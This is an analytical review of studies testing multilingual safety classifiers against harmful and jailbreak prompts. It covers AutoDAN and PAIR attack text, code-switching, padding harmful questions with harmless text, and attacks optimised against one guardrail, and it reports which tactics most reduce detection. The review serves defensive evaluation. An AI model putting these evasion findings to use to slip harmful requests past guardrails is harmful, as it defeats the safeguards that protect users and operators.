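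The paper prints two AutoDAN examples, one in Italian and one in Korean. Both contain the harmful question in full and in plain words, so a guardrail that understood the language would have enough information to label them unsafe.

The guardrails ran with greedy decoding, so each one always chose its most probable next token. For a classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe", this is close to a fixed threshold of 0.5. Some of the missed prompts may have had an unsafe score just below that, and an operator could catch these by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. Others may have had scores near zero. F1 scores from a single setting can't distinguish between these cases.

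### From F1 scores to detection rates

On this test, F1 makes the guardrails look better than they were. MultiJail has no safe prompts, so precision is 1 and F1 depends on recall alone. Solving the formula for recall, written as R, gives the detection rate:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

F1 × (1 + R) = 2R

F1 = R × (2 − F1)

R = F1 / (2 − F1)

Llama Guard 2 scored an F1 of about 0.40 on the AutoDAN prompts, which corresponds to a detection rate of about one in four (0.40 / 1.60 = 0.25).

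The formula holds only if every prompt is unsafe. In their later paper on the MrGuard guardrail, Yang and colleagues say they assume this because MultiJail's creators chose its questions to provoke harmful replies. The assumption seems fair, since MrGuard's F1 of 98.22 on the English questions converts to a detection rate of about 96.5%. At most a few per cent of the questions are therefore probably mild enough for a careful classifier to pass.

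Averaging is a bigger source of uncertainty. The conversion is exact if the team pooled the prompts from all the languages and calculated one F1 score. If they averaged separate F1 scores for each language, the formula gives a figure that is somewhat too low. The MrGuard results, for which Yang and colleagues did average F1 scores, suggest the size of the error. DuoGuard had F1 scores of 73.60 on MultiJail in one group of languages and 30.20 in another. Those scores convert to about 58% and 18%, with a mean of 38%, while converting the mean F1 of 51.90 gives 35%.

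The average F1 also sets an upper limit on the average detection rate, because recall can't be higher than F1 on a set with only unsafe prompts. If each language counted equally, the true rates on the AutoDAN prompts therefore lie between the two columns below, whichever way the team averaged.

| Guardrail | Detection rate if the team pooled the prompts | Highest possible rate if the team averaged F1 over languages |
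|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | about 57% | about 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 | about 51% | about 68% |
| Llama Guard 2 | about 25% | about 40% |
| MD-Judge | about 7% | about 13% |

The upper figures are unlikely because a guardrail would reach them only if it caught every prompt in some languages and none in the rest. Even at the upper figures, MD-Judge missed at least 87% of the prompts and Llama Guard 2 missed most of them. The order of Aegis-Defensive and Llama Guard 3 is less certain because their ranges overlap.

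### Two baselines give two different drops

MD-Judge caught about 99% of the prompts when the non-English question came with the English handwritten instruction, but about 7% when the question came with an AutoDAN instruction in the same language.

More than three quarters of that 92-point fall comes from removing the English instruction rather than from adding AutoDAN. MD-Judge also did badly on the translated questions alone. For all four guardrails, the detection rate on AutoDAN prompts was only about 11 to 21 points below the rate on those bare questions, which puts MD-Judge's rate without any instruction between about 18% and 28%.

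By contrast, the handwritten instruction lowered the scores of the two Llama Guard models. Their scores therefore fell less from the handwritten version to the AutoDAN version than from the bare questions to the AutoDAN version. A comparison with only the handwritten baseline would suggest that AutoDAN severely weakens MD-Judge but only modestly weakens Llama Guard.

The bare questions are the better baseline because they show how well the guardrail handled the harmful request before anyone added text to it. The fall of 11 to 21 points was a larger proportional loss for some guardrails than for others. Aegis-Defensive and Llama Guard 3 lost less than a third of the prompts they had been catching, while MD-Judge, which had caught few to begin with, lost more than half.

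A later measurement supports the baseline for Llama Guard 3. In the MrGuard paper, Yang and colleagues ran it on bare MultiJail questions in Swahili, Italian and Korean and got an F1 of 75.25. This converts to a detection rate of about 60%, roughly 9 points above its rate on the AutoDAN prompts. That gap is close to the low end of the 2024 range, though it should not match exactly because the two tests used different sets of languages.

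Aegis-Defensive is a further-trained version of Llama Guard, so three of the four guardrails come from one family. The similar falls across all four are therefore weaker evidence that adding a long instruction has a general effect than they would be if the guardrails were unrelated.

### The missing controls

The team would have needed to vary language and automation separately to tell their effects apart. The table shows the four combinations for a non-English question, with MD-Judge's detection rates where they exist.

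| Language of the jailbreak instruction | Handwritten instruction | Instruction found by search |
|---|---|---|
| English | about 99% | not tested |
| Same language as the question | not tested | about 7% |

The two filled cells differ in both language and search, so they are consistent with any split of the 92 points between the two factors. If the handwritten instruction, translated into the language of the question, had scored 90%, translation would account for 9 points and the search for the other 83. If it had scored 10%, translation would account for 89 points and the search for 3.

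Filling one empty cell would give one possible split, but checking for an interaction requires filling both. A search might weaken MD-Judge only slightly in English, which it handles well, but a great deal in Bengali. The loss from automation would then depend on the language, and no single percentage could describe it.

MD-Judge's score on the bare questions suggests that the classifier doesn't understand the languages involved well, which makes a high figure for the translated handwritten instruction less likely. A high figure is still possible, because a translated role-play might contain names or phrases that the classifier recognises.

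Deng and colleagues tested the condition in the table's lower-left cell in 2023, but on ChatGPT rather than a guardrail. Their result can't fill that cell, because translating an instruction can make a chat model safer and a guardrail worse. The experiment does show that the control was practical, because it required only a machine translation of one text.

The nearest evidence on AutoDAN searches run in English comes from Xin and colleagues' test of the original Llama Guard. The classifier flagged 96% of plain harmful prompts in English but only about two thirds of English AutoDAN prompts. This drop of around 30 points is larger than any drop from bare questions in the multilingual test. The comparison is loose because the classifier was an older version and the questions may have differed, but the result suggests that AutoDAN-style instructions weaken detection in English too.

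Even the complete two-by-two design would not rule out the effect of extra text, because an AutoDAN prompt is longer than a bare question and added length alone can hide a harmful request from a guardrail. In the MrGuard paper, Yang and colleagues placed harmful questions from MultiJail among harmless Vietnamese ones, and Llama Guard 3 almost stopped detecting them. On XSafety, its detection rate also fell, from roughly 44% to 3% (again converted from F1). Nobody had optimised the Vietnamese padding against any model, but it reduced Llama Guard 3's detection far more than the AutoDAN instructions did. A proper test would therefore put the same question inside harmless text of the same length and in the same language as the AutoDAN instruction.

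The search also starts from existing text and rewrites it. If the translated starting text already lowered detection by 15 points, the rewriting did not reduce it further. Comparing detection before and after the search would test this with little extra work, because the team must have had both versions.

In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen list language choice, translation and code-switching as distinct ways to weaken a model's safety training. Soham Dan also worked on the 2024 study, whose AutoDAN test doesn't separate the language of the instruction from how it was written.

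### Machine translation

The AutoDAN prompts combine human and machine translation. Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate the MultiJail questions, and a separate group of native speakers checked a sample, with a target pass rate above 97%. The 2024 team used Google Translate for the search's starting text.

Poorly translated prompts would still be harmful, because the harmful question stays intact, but they are less typical of what a fluent speaker would write. In the Italian example, the question does not fit the grammar of the sentence around it, which an Italian reader would notice at once. Such a sentence might be harder for a guardrail to interpret, so clumsy text could explain some of the fall in detection. Awkward phrasing could also increase detection if a classifier associates it with harmful prompts.

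Human ratings in the MrGuard paper suggest that text can drift further from its source when a program rewrites it after translation. Yang and colleagues asked one native speaker each of Arabic, Chinese and Russian to rate 100 sentences that GPT-4o-mini had translated or adapted from English. A score of 2 meant that both the meaning and the safety label had survived, and 0 meant that the label had changed. Plain translations averaged between 1.75 and 1.98, while versions that the model had deliberately made idiomatic and hard to translate back averaged between 1.32 and 1.75. One rater per language is thin evidence, and the rewriting had a different purpose from AutoDAN's.

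A test with instructions written or corrected by native speakers would show whether this matters. Attackers also use machine translation, so the existing prompts are not unrealistic, but they are a poor basis for claims about fluent jailbreaks in each language.

### How many prompts, and did they work?

The team did not state how many AutoDAN prompts they generated. If they generated one for each translated MultiJail question, there would be 2,835, and the sampling error on Llama Guard 3's 51% would be about 2 points either way (a 95% margin for independent prompts). With only 100 prompts, the margin would be about 10 points, almost as large as the smallest drop from the bare questions. MD-Judge's 92-point drop from the handwritten baseline is much larger than either margin.

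The prompts are not independent, so the real margins of error are wider. The Italian and Korean examples contain different questions, but their instructions are nearly identical in translation, so a large set might include few distinct instructions. The questions also repeat across languages. In Deng and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to an average of 10.19% of the bare non-English questions. If failures in the nine languages had been independent, at least 62% of the questions would have drawn an unsafe reply in at least one language. The actual figure was 44.76%, because the same questions tended to draw unsafe replies in several languages.

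Deng and colleagues describe an adaptive attack, in which someone tries each language until one works. With the English role-play instruction, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 40.71% of non-English prompts on average, but to 79.05% of the questions in at least one language. The 2024 detection rates are also averages, so Llama Guard 3's rate of 51% may overstate its protection against an attacker who can choose languages in which it does poorly.

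The study doesn't report how often the prompts succeeded against the target model, so an unknown share may have produced a refusal or a useless answer. A guardrail should still flag those prompts, since each contains a harmful question, but missing them would do little practical harm. Liu and colleagues' English results are not a reliable basis for estimating the success rate, because AutoDAN worked far better against Vicuna than against Llama 2.

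The team could have reported detection separately for successful and failed prompts. This would have shown whether the prompts that get past a guardrail also work on the target model, or whether their wording is too muddled for the guardrail to flag and for the target model to follow.

### What Aegis-Defensive's false alarms do to its score

Aegis-Defensive had the highest detection rate of the four classifiers, but it also flagged many safe prompts in low-resource languages, which makes that rate hard to interpret.

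A guardrail that flagged 57% of all prompts at random would match Aegis-Defensive's detection rate on MultiJail, but its false positive rate would also be 57%. The gap between the two rates, measured in the same language and on the same kind of prompt, shows how well a guardrail distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The AutoDAN test has no harmless prompts, so that gap is unknown for all four guardrails.

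The same over-flagging may explain why its XSafety score is higher outside English. Its F1 scores on XSafety correspond to detection rates of about 58% outside English and 51% in English.

However, over-flagging is unlikely to explain the whole 57% on AutoDAN prompts. The team counted Bengali and Swahili as low-resource, and these are two of MultiJail's nine non-English languages. If the AutoDAN test weighted all nine equally and Aegis-Defensive flagged every prompt in those two, its average across the other seven would still be about 45%. The true average for those seven is probably higher, since flagging everything is an extreme case, but false alarms could also have raised it.

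Adding harmless questions to the test would require deciding what the guardrail is for. If a jailbreak instruction contains a question about baking bread, a guardrail meant to detect harmful subject matter should label the prompt safe, but an operator who wants to stop all jailbreak attempts may prefer to block it. MD-Judge's 99% with the English handwritten instruction could reflect detection of either harmful subject matter or the jailbreak instruction itself, and testing it with the bread question would show which.

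### The team's follow-up

The 2025 MrGuard paper does not fill these gaps. Yang and colleagues cite the earlier study as a preprint and test other multilingual attacks, but not AutoDAN. They kept only Llama Guard 3 from the original four guardrails, so MD-Judge's fall to 7% remains a single result from one set of prompts.

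## What newer classifiers detect in 2025 and 2026 tests

Among recent tests of multilingual guardrails, BabelSafe comes closest to repeating the 2024 experiment, because it used AutoDAN to help produce its hardest prompts. OpenAI's open guardrail gpt-oss-safeguard caught 72% of BabelSafe's harmful queries in their ordinary form and 44% with the attack text added. Detection rates for most other guardrails barely changed, but only because those guardrails missed most of the queries even without the attack text.

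Few tests combine languages and jailbreaks in this way. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a new guardrail, lists its multilingual and jailbreak test sets under separate headings, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also separates them. A guardrail could do well on both kinds of test set and still miss a jailbreak written in Korean.

### Harmful questions with no attack added

*ML-BENCH&GUARD* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 existing guardrails on older multilingual benchmarks as well as its own. A revision of the paper renamed its benchmark from ML-Bench to BabelSafe and its guardrail from ML-Guard to BabelGuard. Two of the older benchmarks, MultiJail and Yoo and colleagues' code-switched version of its questions, contain only unsafe prompts. The table gives detection rates converted from the F1 scores on these two sets. The MultiJail rates have the same uncertainty about averaging over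 languages as in the 2024 study.

| Guardrail | MultiJail questions | Code-switched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 40% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 46% | 44% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 49% | 41% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63% | 39% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 64% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 67% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 74% | 65% |

The best newer guardrails caught far more of the plain questions than Llama Guard 3 did, but Llama Guard 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor. Even the best of the seven guardrails missed about a quarter of the questions.

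On the code-switching prompts, which mix more languages at once than MrGuard's, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard lost more than 20 points, while PolyGuard-Qwen gained 4. These results only partly fit the MrGuard finding that mixed-language prompts are no harder than translated ones.

Scores from separate studies are hard to compare even for the same guardrail. Llama Guard 3 caught about 63% of unmixed MultiJail questions in the MrGuard test and 46% here. The two teams averaged over different sets of languages, which may explain the gap.

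Results for individual languages can vary much more than these averages. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores (out of 100) in English and seven languages used in Southeast Asia. ShieldGemma 2B, a small guardrail from Google, scored 42.2 in English, 29.7 in Thai and 3.1 in Burmese. F1 depends on the classification threshold. The area under the curve, which does not, was 79.1, 76.0 and 57.2 for the same three languages. The classifier therefore separated safe from unsafe text almost as well in Thai as in English, and a lower threshold would probably have recovered much of the loss. Changing the threshold would have helped much less in Burmese. The 4-billion-parameter SEA-Guard model had an F1 score of 77.0 in Burmese, but it also flagged 22% of the safe items.

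### How BabelSafe makes its queries harder

Zhao and colleagues took their definitions of "unsafe" from regulations and official policy documents. The revised benchmark covers 12 languages in 13 settings, because French appears once for France and once for Canada. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language. Language models then wrote queries about those rules in the same language, so the queries are not translations from English.

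The queries come in three levels:

- Seed queries ask for something that breaks a specific rule. Each unsafe query has a safe counterpart with similar wording and a harmless purpose.
- Refined queries present the same aim as a professional or bureaucratic request. Their safe counterparts mention the forbidden practice but ask for something legitimate.
- Attack-enhanced queries consist of an unsafe refined query with extra text after it, designed to make a guardrail label the whole prompt safe.

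Zhao and colleagues used AutoDAN and PAIR for the extra text. PAIR is a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt. They report one combined score, so AutoDAN's share of the effect is unknown.

The 2024 search optimised its text against a chat model, whereas Zhao and colleagues optimised theirs to fool a small guardrail classifier called PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol. They therefore tested the other guardrails on text tuned against a different classifier. Like the 2024 study, the benchmark doesn't show how often the queries would have worked on a chatbot.

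### Detection before and after the attack

The table shows detection rates for the three levels and, in the last column, the share of safe refined queries that each guardrail wrongly flagged. The figures come from the first version of the paper, which also included Hindi. In the revised version, the attack-enhanced rates are 43% for gpt-oss-safeguard, 8% for PolyGuard-Qwen and 3% for Qwen3Guard 8B, all within about a percentage point of those in the table.

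| Guardrail | Seed | Refined | Attack-enhanced | False positives, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 33% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 40% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 48% | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 59% | 13% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30% | 16% | 18% | 1% |
| DuoGuard 1.5B | 36% | 21% | 20% | 10% |
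| PolyGuard-Qwen | 68% | 21% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% | 47% | 45% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 72% | 44% | 0% |
| BabelGuard-1.5B | 83% | 57% | 50% | 5% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 97% | 92% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard 8B's detection rate fell by 2 points between refined and attack-enhanced queries, while gpt-oss-safeguard's fell by 28. The smaller drop doesn't show that Qwen3Guard resists the attack better, because of a floor effect. It caught only 4% of the refined queries, so it had only 4 points to lose. Its proportional loss is too uncertain to be useful, since rounding puts it anywhere between 29% and 67% of the queries it had been catching.

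Three guardrails detected slightly more after the attack. Nemotron Safety Guard rose from 13% to 18%, perhaps because the added text itself looked suspicious. Llama Guard 3 1B's detection rate stayed near 46% throughout, but it also flagged 45% of safe refined queries, so it did little better than guessing. Its 45% on the attack-enhanced queries, slightly above gpt-oss-safeguard's 44%, is therefore little evidence of better detection.

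PolyGuard-Qwen's detection rate fell from 21% to 7%, the largest proportional loss among guardrails that had caught at least a tenth of the refined queries. It belongs to the same family as the attack's target, PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol, which is consistent with the attack transferring best to closely related models, but one pair is not enough to establish the pattern.

The best evidence that the attack text can cause a large drop comes from classifiers that started well above the floor, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and a version of BabelGuard-1.5B that Zhao and colleagues trained only on BabelSafe data. The BabelGuard model caught 89% of refined queries but 52% of attack-enhanced ones, a loss of 37 points. BabelGuard-7B lost only about 5 points, so a high starting score doesn't necessarily lead to a large drop.

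A weaker floor effect may also have influenced the 2024 results. MD-Judge caught at most about 28% of the bare questions in that test, which limited how far AutoDAN could lower its score.

### Why most guardrails missed the refined queries

Weak support for some languages can't be the main reason for the low scores on refined queries. Qwen3Guard 8B caught about 63% of MultiJail questions, which include some in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. It caught only 4% of BabelSafe's refined queries, which are in languages with much more training text, such as German and Spanish.

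The benchmark's definition of "unsafe" is a better explanation. Its Italian rules, for example, cover technical documentation, incident reports and cooperation with authorities as well as prohibited uses of AI. A query can break a rule by asking for help hiding a required label on AI-generated content or deploying a system without the required human oversight. There is no particular reason to expect a guardrail trained to recognise violence, hate speech and weapons to flag such a request, especially when it reads like office correspondence. The query may fall outside the guardrail's own policy even though the benchmark counts it as missed.

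The rules also differ between languages. The Chinese set has 157 rules and the Turkish set has 10, while the Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish sets all draw on the EU AI Act. A difference in results between two languages could therefore come from the rules or from the language.

Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard-7B the relevant risk category and rule alongside each query, because both can apply a policy supplied by the user. The other guardrails had to rely on their usual definitions. Gpt-oss-safeguard was about 4 points ahead of Qwen3Guard 8B on MultiJail, but 68 points ahead on refined queries. The rule text probably accounts for much of that difference, although Zhao and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard without it.

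An operator would not know in advance which rule a user was about to break, so Zhao and colleagues tried a more realistic version in which BabelGuard-7B received three to six candidate rules. It caught 92% of the refined queries in a sample of 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 14% of 100 safe ones. The result is encouraging, but six rules are far fewer than the 157 in the Chinese set.

gpt-oss-safeguard's slow speed also limits how far its result applies to ordinary use. On the same hardware, it averaged about 13 seconds per prompt, compared with about a third of a second for Qwen3Guard 8B. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges the delay and describes how the company handles it with Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. Smaller classifiers first decide which content the slower model should assess. A query that they miss might therefore never reach the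 stronger model.

### How much of BabelGuard's lead comes from its training

BabelGuard's 92% on attack-enhanced queries is the best result in the benchmark, but its developers also wrote the test. The training and test queries share the same rules and templates. Zhao and colleagues generated them in separate runs, then searched for near-duplicates and found none, so the model hadn't simply memorised the test. But unlike the competing guardrails, it had been trained on the same kind of material.

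To see how BabelGuard-7B handles unfamiliar rules, Zhao and colleagues withheld 10% of the rules and every query about them, then tested the model at that stage of its training.

| BabelGuard-7B | Refined | Attack-enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, with the rule text | 97% | 92% |
| All rules, without the rule text | 92% | 90% |
| Withheld rules, with the rule text | 72% | 70% |
| Withheld rules, without the rule text | 56% | 48% |

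The text made little difference for rules that the finished model had learned. It raised detection of attack-enhanced queries by 22 points for withheld rules, but the result was still 22 points below the headline score. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because the withheld-rule tests used an earlier stage of the model and fewer queries. The model had also seen the benchmark's templates, so it could score even lower on an entirely different set of regulations.

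BabelGuard-7B's lead is also much smaller on outside benchmarks than on BabelSafe's refined queries, where the gap was 97% to 21%. It averaged an F1 of 0.81 on the six older benchmarks, compared with 0.77 for PolyGuard-Qwen. When Zhao and colleagues resampled the revised results to estimate the uncertainty, BabelGuard was clearly ahead in four of the eight comparisons and statistically tied in the rest.

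The labels are also open to doubt. Five large language models judged each query against its rule, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the queries on which at least four agreed. The first version of the paper reported 94.3% agreement between human annotators and the labels. The revised version reports lower agreement by query type, with 88.1% for seed queries and 82.8% for both refined and attack-enhanced queries. These figures count individual judgements, and a majority vote among the ten annotators might well agree with the labels more often.

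BabelGuard-7B agreed with the labels on attack-enhanced queries more often than the individual annotators did. This may partly reflect the model's training on labels produced by the same procedure, and it doesn't mean that the model judges these cases better than people do. Human agreement was equal on refined and attack-enhanced queries, which suggests that the added text did not make the harm much harder for people to see. gpt-oss-safeguard's 28-point fall is therefore more likely a classifier failure than a sign that the attack made the queries ambiguous.

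BabelSafe shows little about how language affects the attack. Zhao and colleagues report F1 by language only for BabelGuard-7B, and not for attack-enhanced queries. On refined queries, the model's F1 ranged from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese, with English at 0.92. All 12 languages have plenty of training text, so the benchmark doesn't show what happens in languages with less, such as Bengali or Swahili.

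### SEALSBench and handwritten jailbreaks

SEALSBench, the benchmark in *SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025), has an English baseline and several lower-resource languages, but no AutoDAN prompts. Shan and Yang used Google Translate to translate English prompts into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The jailbreak prompts use nine existing techniques, including role-play, nested fiction, ciphers and requests disguised as programming tasks.

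| Guardrail | Plain harmful prompts, English | Plain harmful prompts, nine other languages | Jailbreak prompts, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.78% | 49.63% | 41.02% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.74% | 29.4% | 21.91% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | about 45% | about 45% | about 45% |

The first two columns can be compared fairly directly because the non-English prompts are translations of the English ones. Llama Guard 3 8B scored about 9 points lower on the translated prompts, and OpenAI Moderation scored about 30 points lower. Some of each drop could come from bad machine translation rather than the classifiers' weak language skills, particularly in languages that Google Translate handles less well.

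The 41.02% is much harder to interpret. Shan and Yang report that it is 18 points below the plain English score, but the two sets of prompts differ in more than language and the presence of a jailbreak. The plain prompts come from the BeaverTails dataset, while the questions inside the jailbreaks come from four other datasets. If those questions were easier or harder for Llama Guard to recognise, its score would have changed even without a jailbreak. There is also no separate score for English jailbreaks. If Llama Guard caught 41% of those too, the language would have added nothing to the effect of the jailbreak.

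The jailbreaks were unusual prompts even before translation. One of the nine techniques relies on a request in Zulu, so even its "English" version is partly in another language. Others contain ciphers or code, which translation software might leave unchanged, alter or break. Llama Guard 3 8B caught fewer than 30% of the prompts for four techniques, including the Zulu one and two that disguise requests as code, so the average depends on which techniques were included.

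Comparing the last two columns instead avoids the change from English to mostly non-English prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B loses about 9 points and OpenAI Moderation about 7. As in BabelSafe, the smaller drop is misleading, because OpenAI Moderation started lower and lost a larger share of what it had been catching (about 25%, compared with 17% for Llama Guard). The change of source datasets affects this comparison too.

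Llama Guard 3 1B looks unusually stable here, as it does in BabelSafe, but in both cases it was probably close to guessing. Its precision on the whole test set was 36%, the same as a classifier would get by flagging prompts at random, because 36% of the prompts are unsafe.

The new guardrail, SEALGuard, caught 97% of the harmful prompts, and its precision of 99% implies false alarms on about 0.6% of the safe ones. It was trained on a small part of the same benchmark, with the same jailbreak techniques. The safe prompts were also easy to tell apart, because they were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection rather than harmless questions about sensitive subjects. SEALGuard's false positive rate could be much higher on safe prompts like BabelSafe's, which deliberately mention forbidden practices.

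### Results by language in developers' system cards

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give some results by language, but these cover the chat models' own replies. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model replied harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke the company's policy. Results differed minimally between the seven languages tested (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), none of which is short of training text. For the older Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports single-turn tests in English only, as part of a shortened evaluation. Neither set of results includes a detection rate for a separate guardrail.

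Small differences between languages on plain requests may not carry over to jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that, in tests of two chat models, safeguards against jailbreaks were generally weaker outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, only about half of the replies from at least one of the models were acceptable. Japanese has plenty of training text, so a shortage of it can't fully explain the Japanese result.

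## Why detection falls outside English

Researchers offer four explanations for why guardrails catch fewer harmful prompts outside English: scarce training data, reliance on familiar English wording, internal representations that differ between languages, and translation errors in the tests. Each fits only some of the results. Scarce data has the broadest support, but the shortage of safety examples probably matters as well as the shortage of text. Translation errors are too rare to explain the larger drops in detection. Much of the detailed evidence comes from chat models, so it bears on classifiers only indirectly.

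### Scarce training data

In the 2024 guardrail study, Yang and colleagues compared F1 scores by resource level for one guardrail, Aegis-Defensive, on three sets of translated prompts.

| Languages | Aegis set | Moderation set | ToxicChat set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.95 | 69.33 | 63.83 |
| High-resource | 82.63 | 63.90 | 53.70 |
| Medium-resource | 77.92 | 61.01 | 45.00 |
| Low-resource | 66.69 | 52.18 | 23.08 |

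The scores fall at every step on all three sets. They fall least on the Aegis set, perhaps because the developers had fine-tuned the guardrail on data from the same collection. On ToxicChat, the low-resource score is little more than a third of the English score.

F1 falls both when a classifier misses harmful prompts and when it flags safe ones, so the score alone doesn't show how much of the drop outside English comes from missed prompts. Aegis-Defensive wrongly flagged many safe prompts in low-resource languages. Its F1 in those languages on the Aegis set is almost identical to the F1 Prompt Guard got by flagging every prompt in Xin and colleagues' balanced test.

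"Training data" can mean the ordinary text from which a base model learns a language, or the labelled examples from which a guardrail learns what to flag. A language can have plenty of ordinary text but almost no labelled examples. MD-Judge matched Aegis-Defensive on the English Aegis prompts, with an F1 of 84.62, but scored 35.30 outside English, where Aegis-Defensive scored 78.95. Because both guardrails classified the same prompts in the same languages, the amount of text that exists in those languages can't explain the gap, but differences in their base models or fine-tuning could. Over-flagging may account for some of Aegis-Defensive's lead.

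Unbalanced training examples can cause a multilingual guardrail to make errors outside English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests, harmful prompts were missed much more often when translated than when in English. The developers attribute this to a lack of harmful training examples in those languages. An early design added translated harmful examples but no translated harmless ones, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Chinese has far more text online than most languages, so a general shortage of text is unlikely to have caused this error.

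*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guardrails did best in English, and attributed this to English-heavy training data. The result fits that explanation but doesn't test it, since weaker translations or unfamiliar cultural content could produce the same ranking.

### When English is the least safe language

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found many cases where English was not a model's safest language, which suggests that safety doesn't simply follow the amount of training data. The "guardrails" in the title are the chat models' own refusals, and the Stanford team tested no separate classifiers. They ran 16 commercial chat models at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail questions ten times in each of ten languages,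 producing about 1.9 million replies overall.

English had the highest rate of unsafe replies in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so fewer than 22 of these cases are independent. With one configuration per model, English had the highest rate in six of 16.

Grok had the clearest gap, giving unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Misunderstood prompts explain little of this gap. The team checked Grok's replies in English and three low-resource languages for signs of misunderstanding, and correcting for these changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

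The MultiJail questions may be most effective in English simply because people wrote them in English. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found the same pattern in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety. That is only modest reassurance, because XSafety's creators also relied on translation.

To separate the possible causes, the team used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a person taking a test and each harmful question as a test item:

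P(safe) = sigmoid( a × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms are:

- θ (theta), the model's general ability to respond safely
- δ (delta), the change in that ability in a particular language
- β (beta), how hard the question is to handle safely in English
- γ (gamma), the extra difficulty that a language adds to all questions
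- τ (tau), the extra difficulty of one question in one language, beyond what the other terms predict
- a, how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones

The three language terms, δ, γ and τ, are zero in English.

In an invented example, a = 1, θ = 3.0, δ = −0.2, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2. With τ = 0, the number inside the sigmoid is 2.8 − 0.6 = 2.2, so P(safe) is 0.90. If τ rises to 1.2, perhaps because the translation hides what the user wants, the number falls to 1.0 and P(safe) falls to 0.73. Unsafe replies to this question rise from 10% to 27%, while the model's general ability and the difficulty of the language stay the same. A rise of 1.2 in γ would have the same effect on this question, but it would also make every other question in the language harder.

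The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from each of its τ values would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" questions whose difficulty varied little between languages and held their τ values close to zero. The choice of anchors is imperfect, and the τ values also depend on the reference language. When the team replaced English as the reference, two lists of the 100 highest τ values shared about 55 entries on average. The English result varied less, appearing in 19 to 22 configurations whichever reference language they used.

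### A jailbreak can reverse the order of languages

A jailbreak instruction can also make the safer language the less safe one, as it did for Qwen2.5 7B. Atil and colleagues found the same reversal in the smaller of two Llama models. The table gives the share of unsafe replies.

| Target model | Plain, English | Plain, Telugu | Jailbreak, English | Jailbreak, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 50% | 94.5% | 60% |
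| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 49.5% | 47.5% | 81.5% |

For the 8B model, English was much safer than Telugu on plain requests but much less safe under the jailbreak, which raised the unsafe rate by 88.5 points in English and only 10 in Telugu. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow unusual instructions better in languages they are proficient in, which would make the jailbreak much less effective in Telugu. Their unsafe rate excludes invalid replies, so some of the jailbreak's failures in Telugu may have been garbled answers rather than refusals. The larger model didn't show this reversal between English and Telugu, possibly because it is proficient enough in Telugu to follow the instructions.

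Atil and colleagues' comparison and the Stanford study together show that a language's resource level doesn't determine how safely a chat model behaves in it, which is a reason not to assume a fixed ranking of languages for classifiers. Neither study gives a detection rate for a guardrail that checks prompts, so they don't show that guardrails are worse in English. Most guardrail results so far show better performance in English, although Aegis-Defensive scored higher outside English on XSafety.

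A jailbreak may fail if the target model handles its language poorly, but a guardrail with the same weakness is more likely to miss the attack. The risk is therefore highest when the target model handles a language well and the guardrail doesn't. Operators could easily create this mismatch by putting an English-trained classifier in front of a newer multilingual chatbot.

### English cues in the jailbreak instruction

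Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* that the main obstacle to detecting multilingual jailbreaks is that training in one language ties a classifier's decisions to the surface patterns of attacks in that language, not that the classifier is unable to process other languages.

Yang and colleagues' four MultiJail conditions allow a partial check. The detection rates below are converted from their F1 scores, and the earlier uncertainty about averaging still applies.

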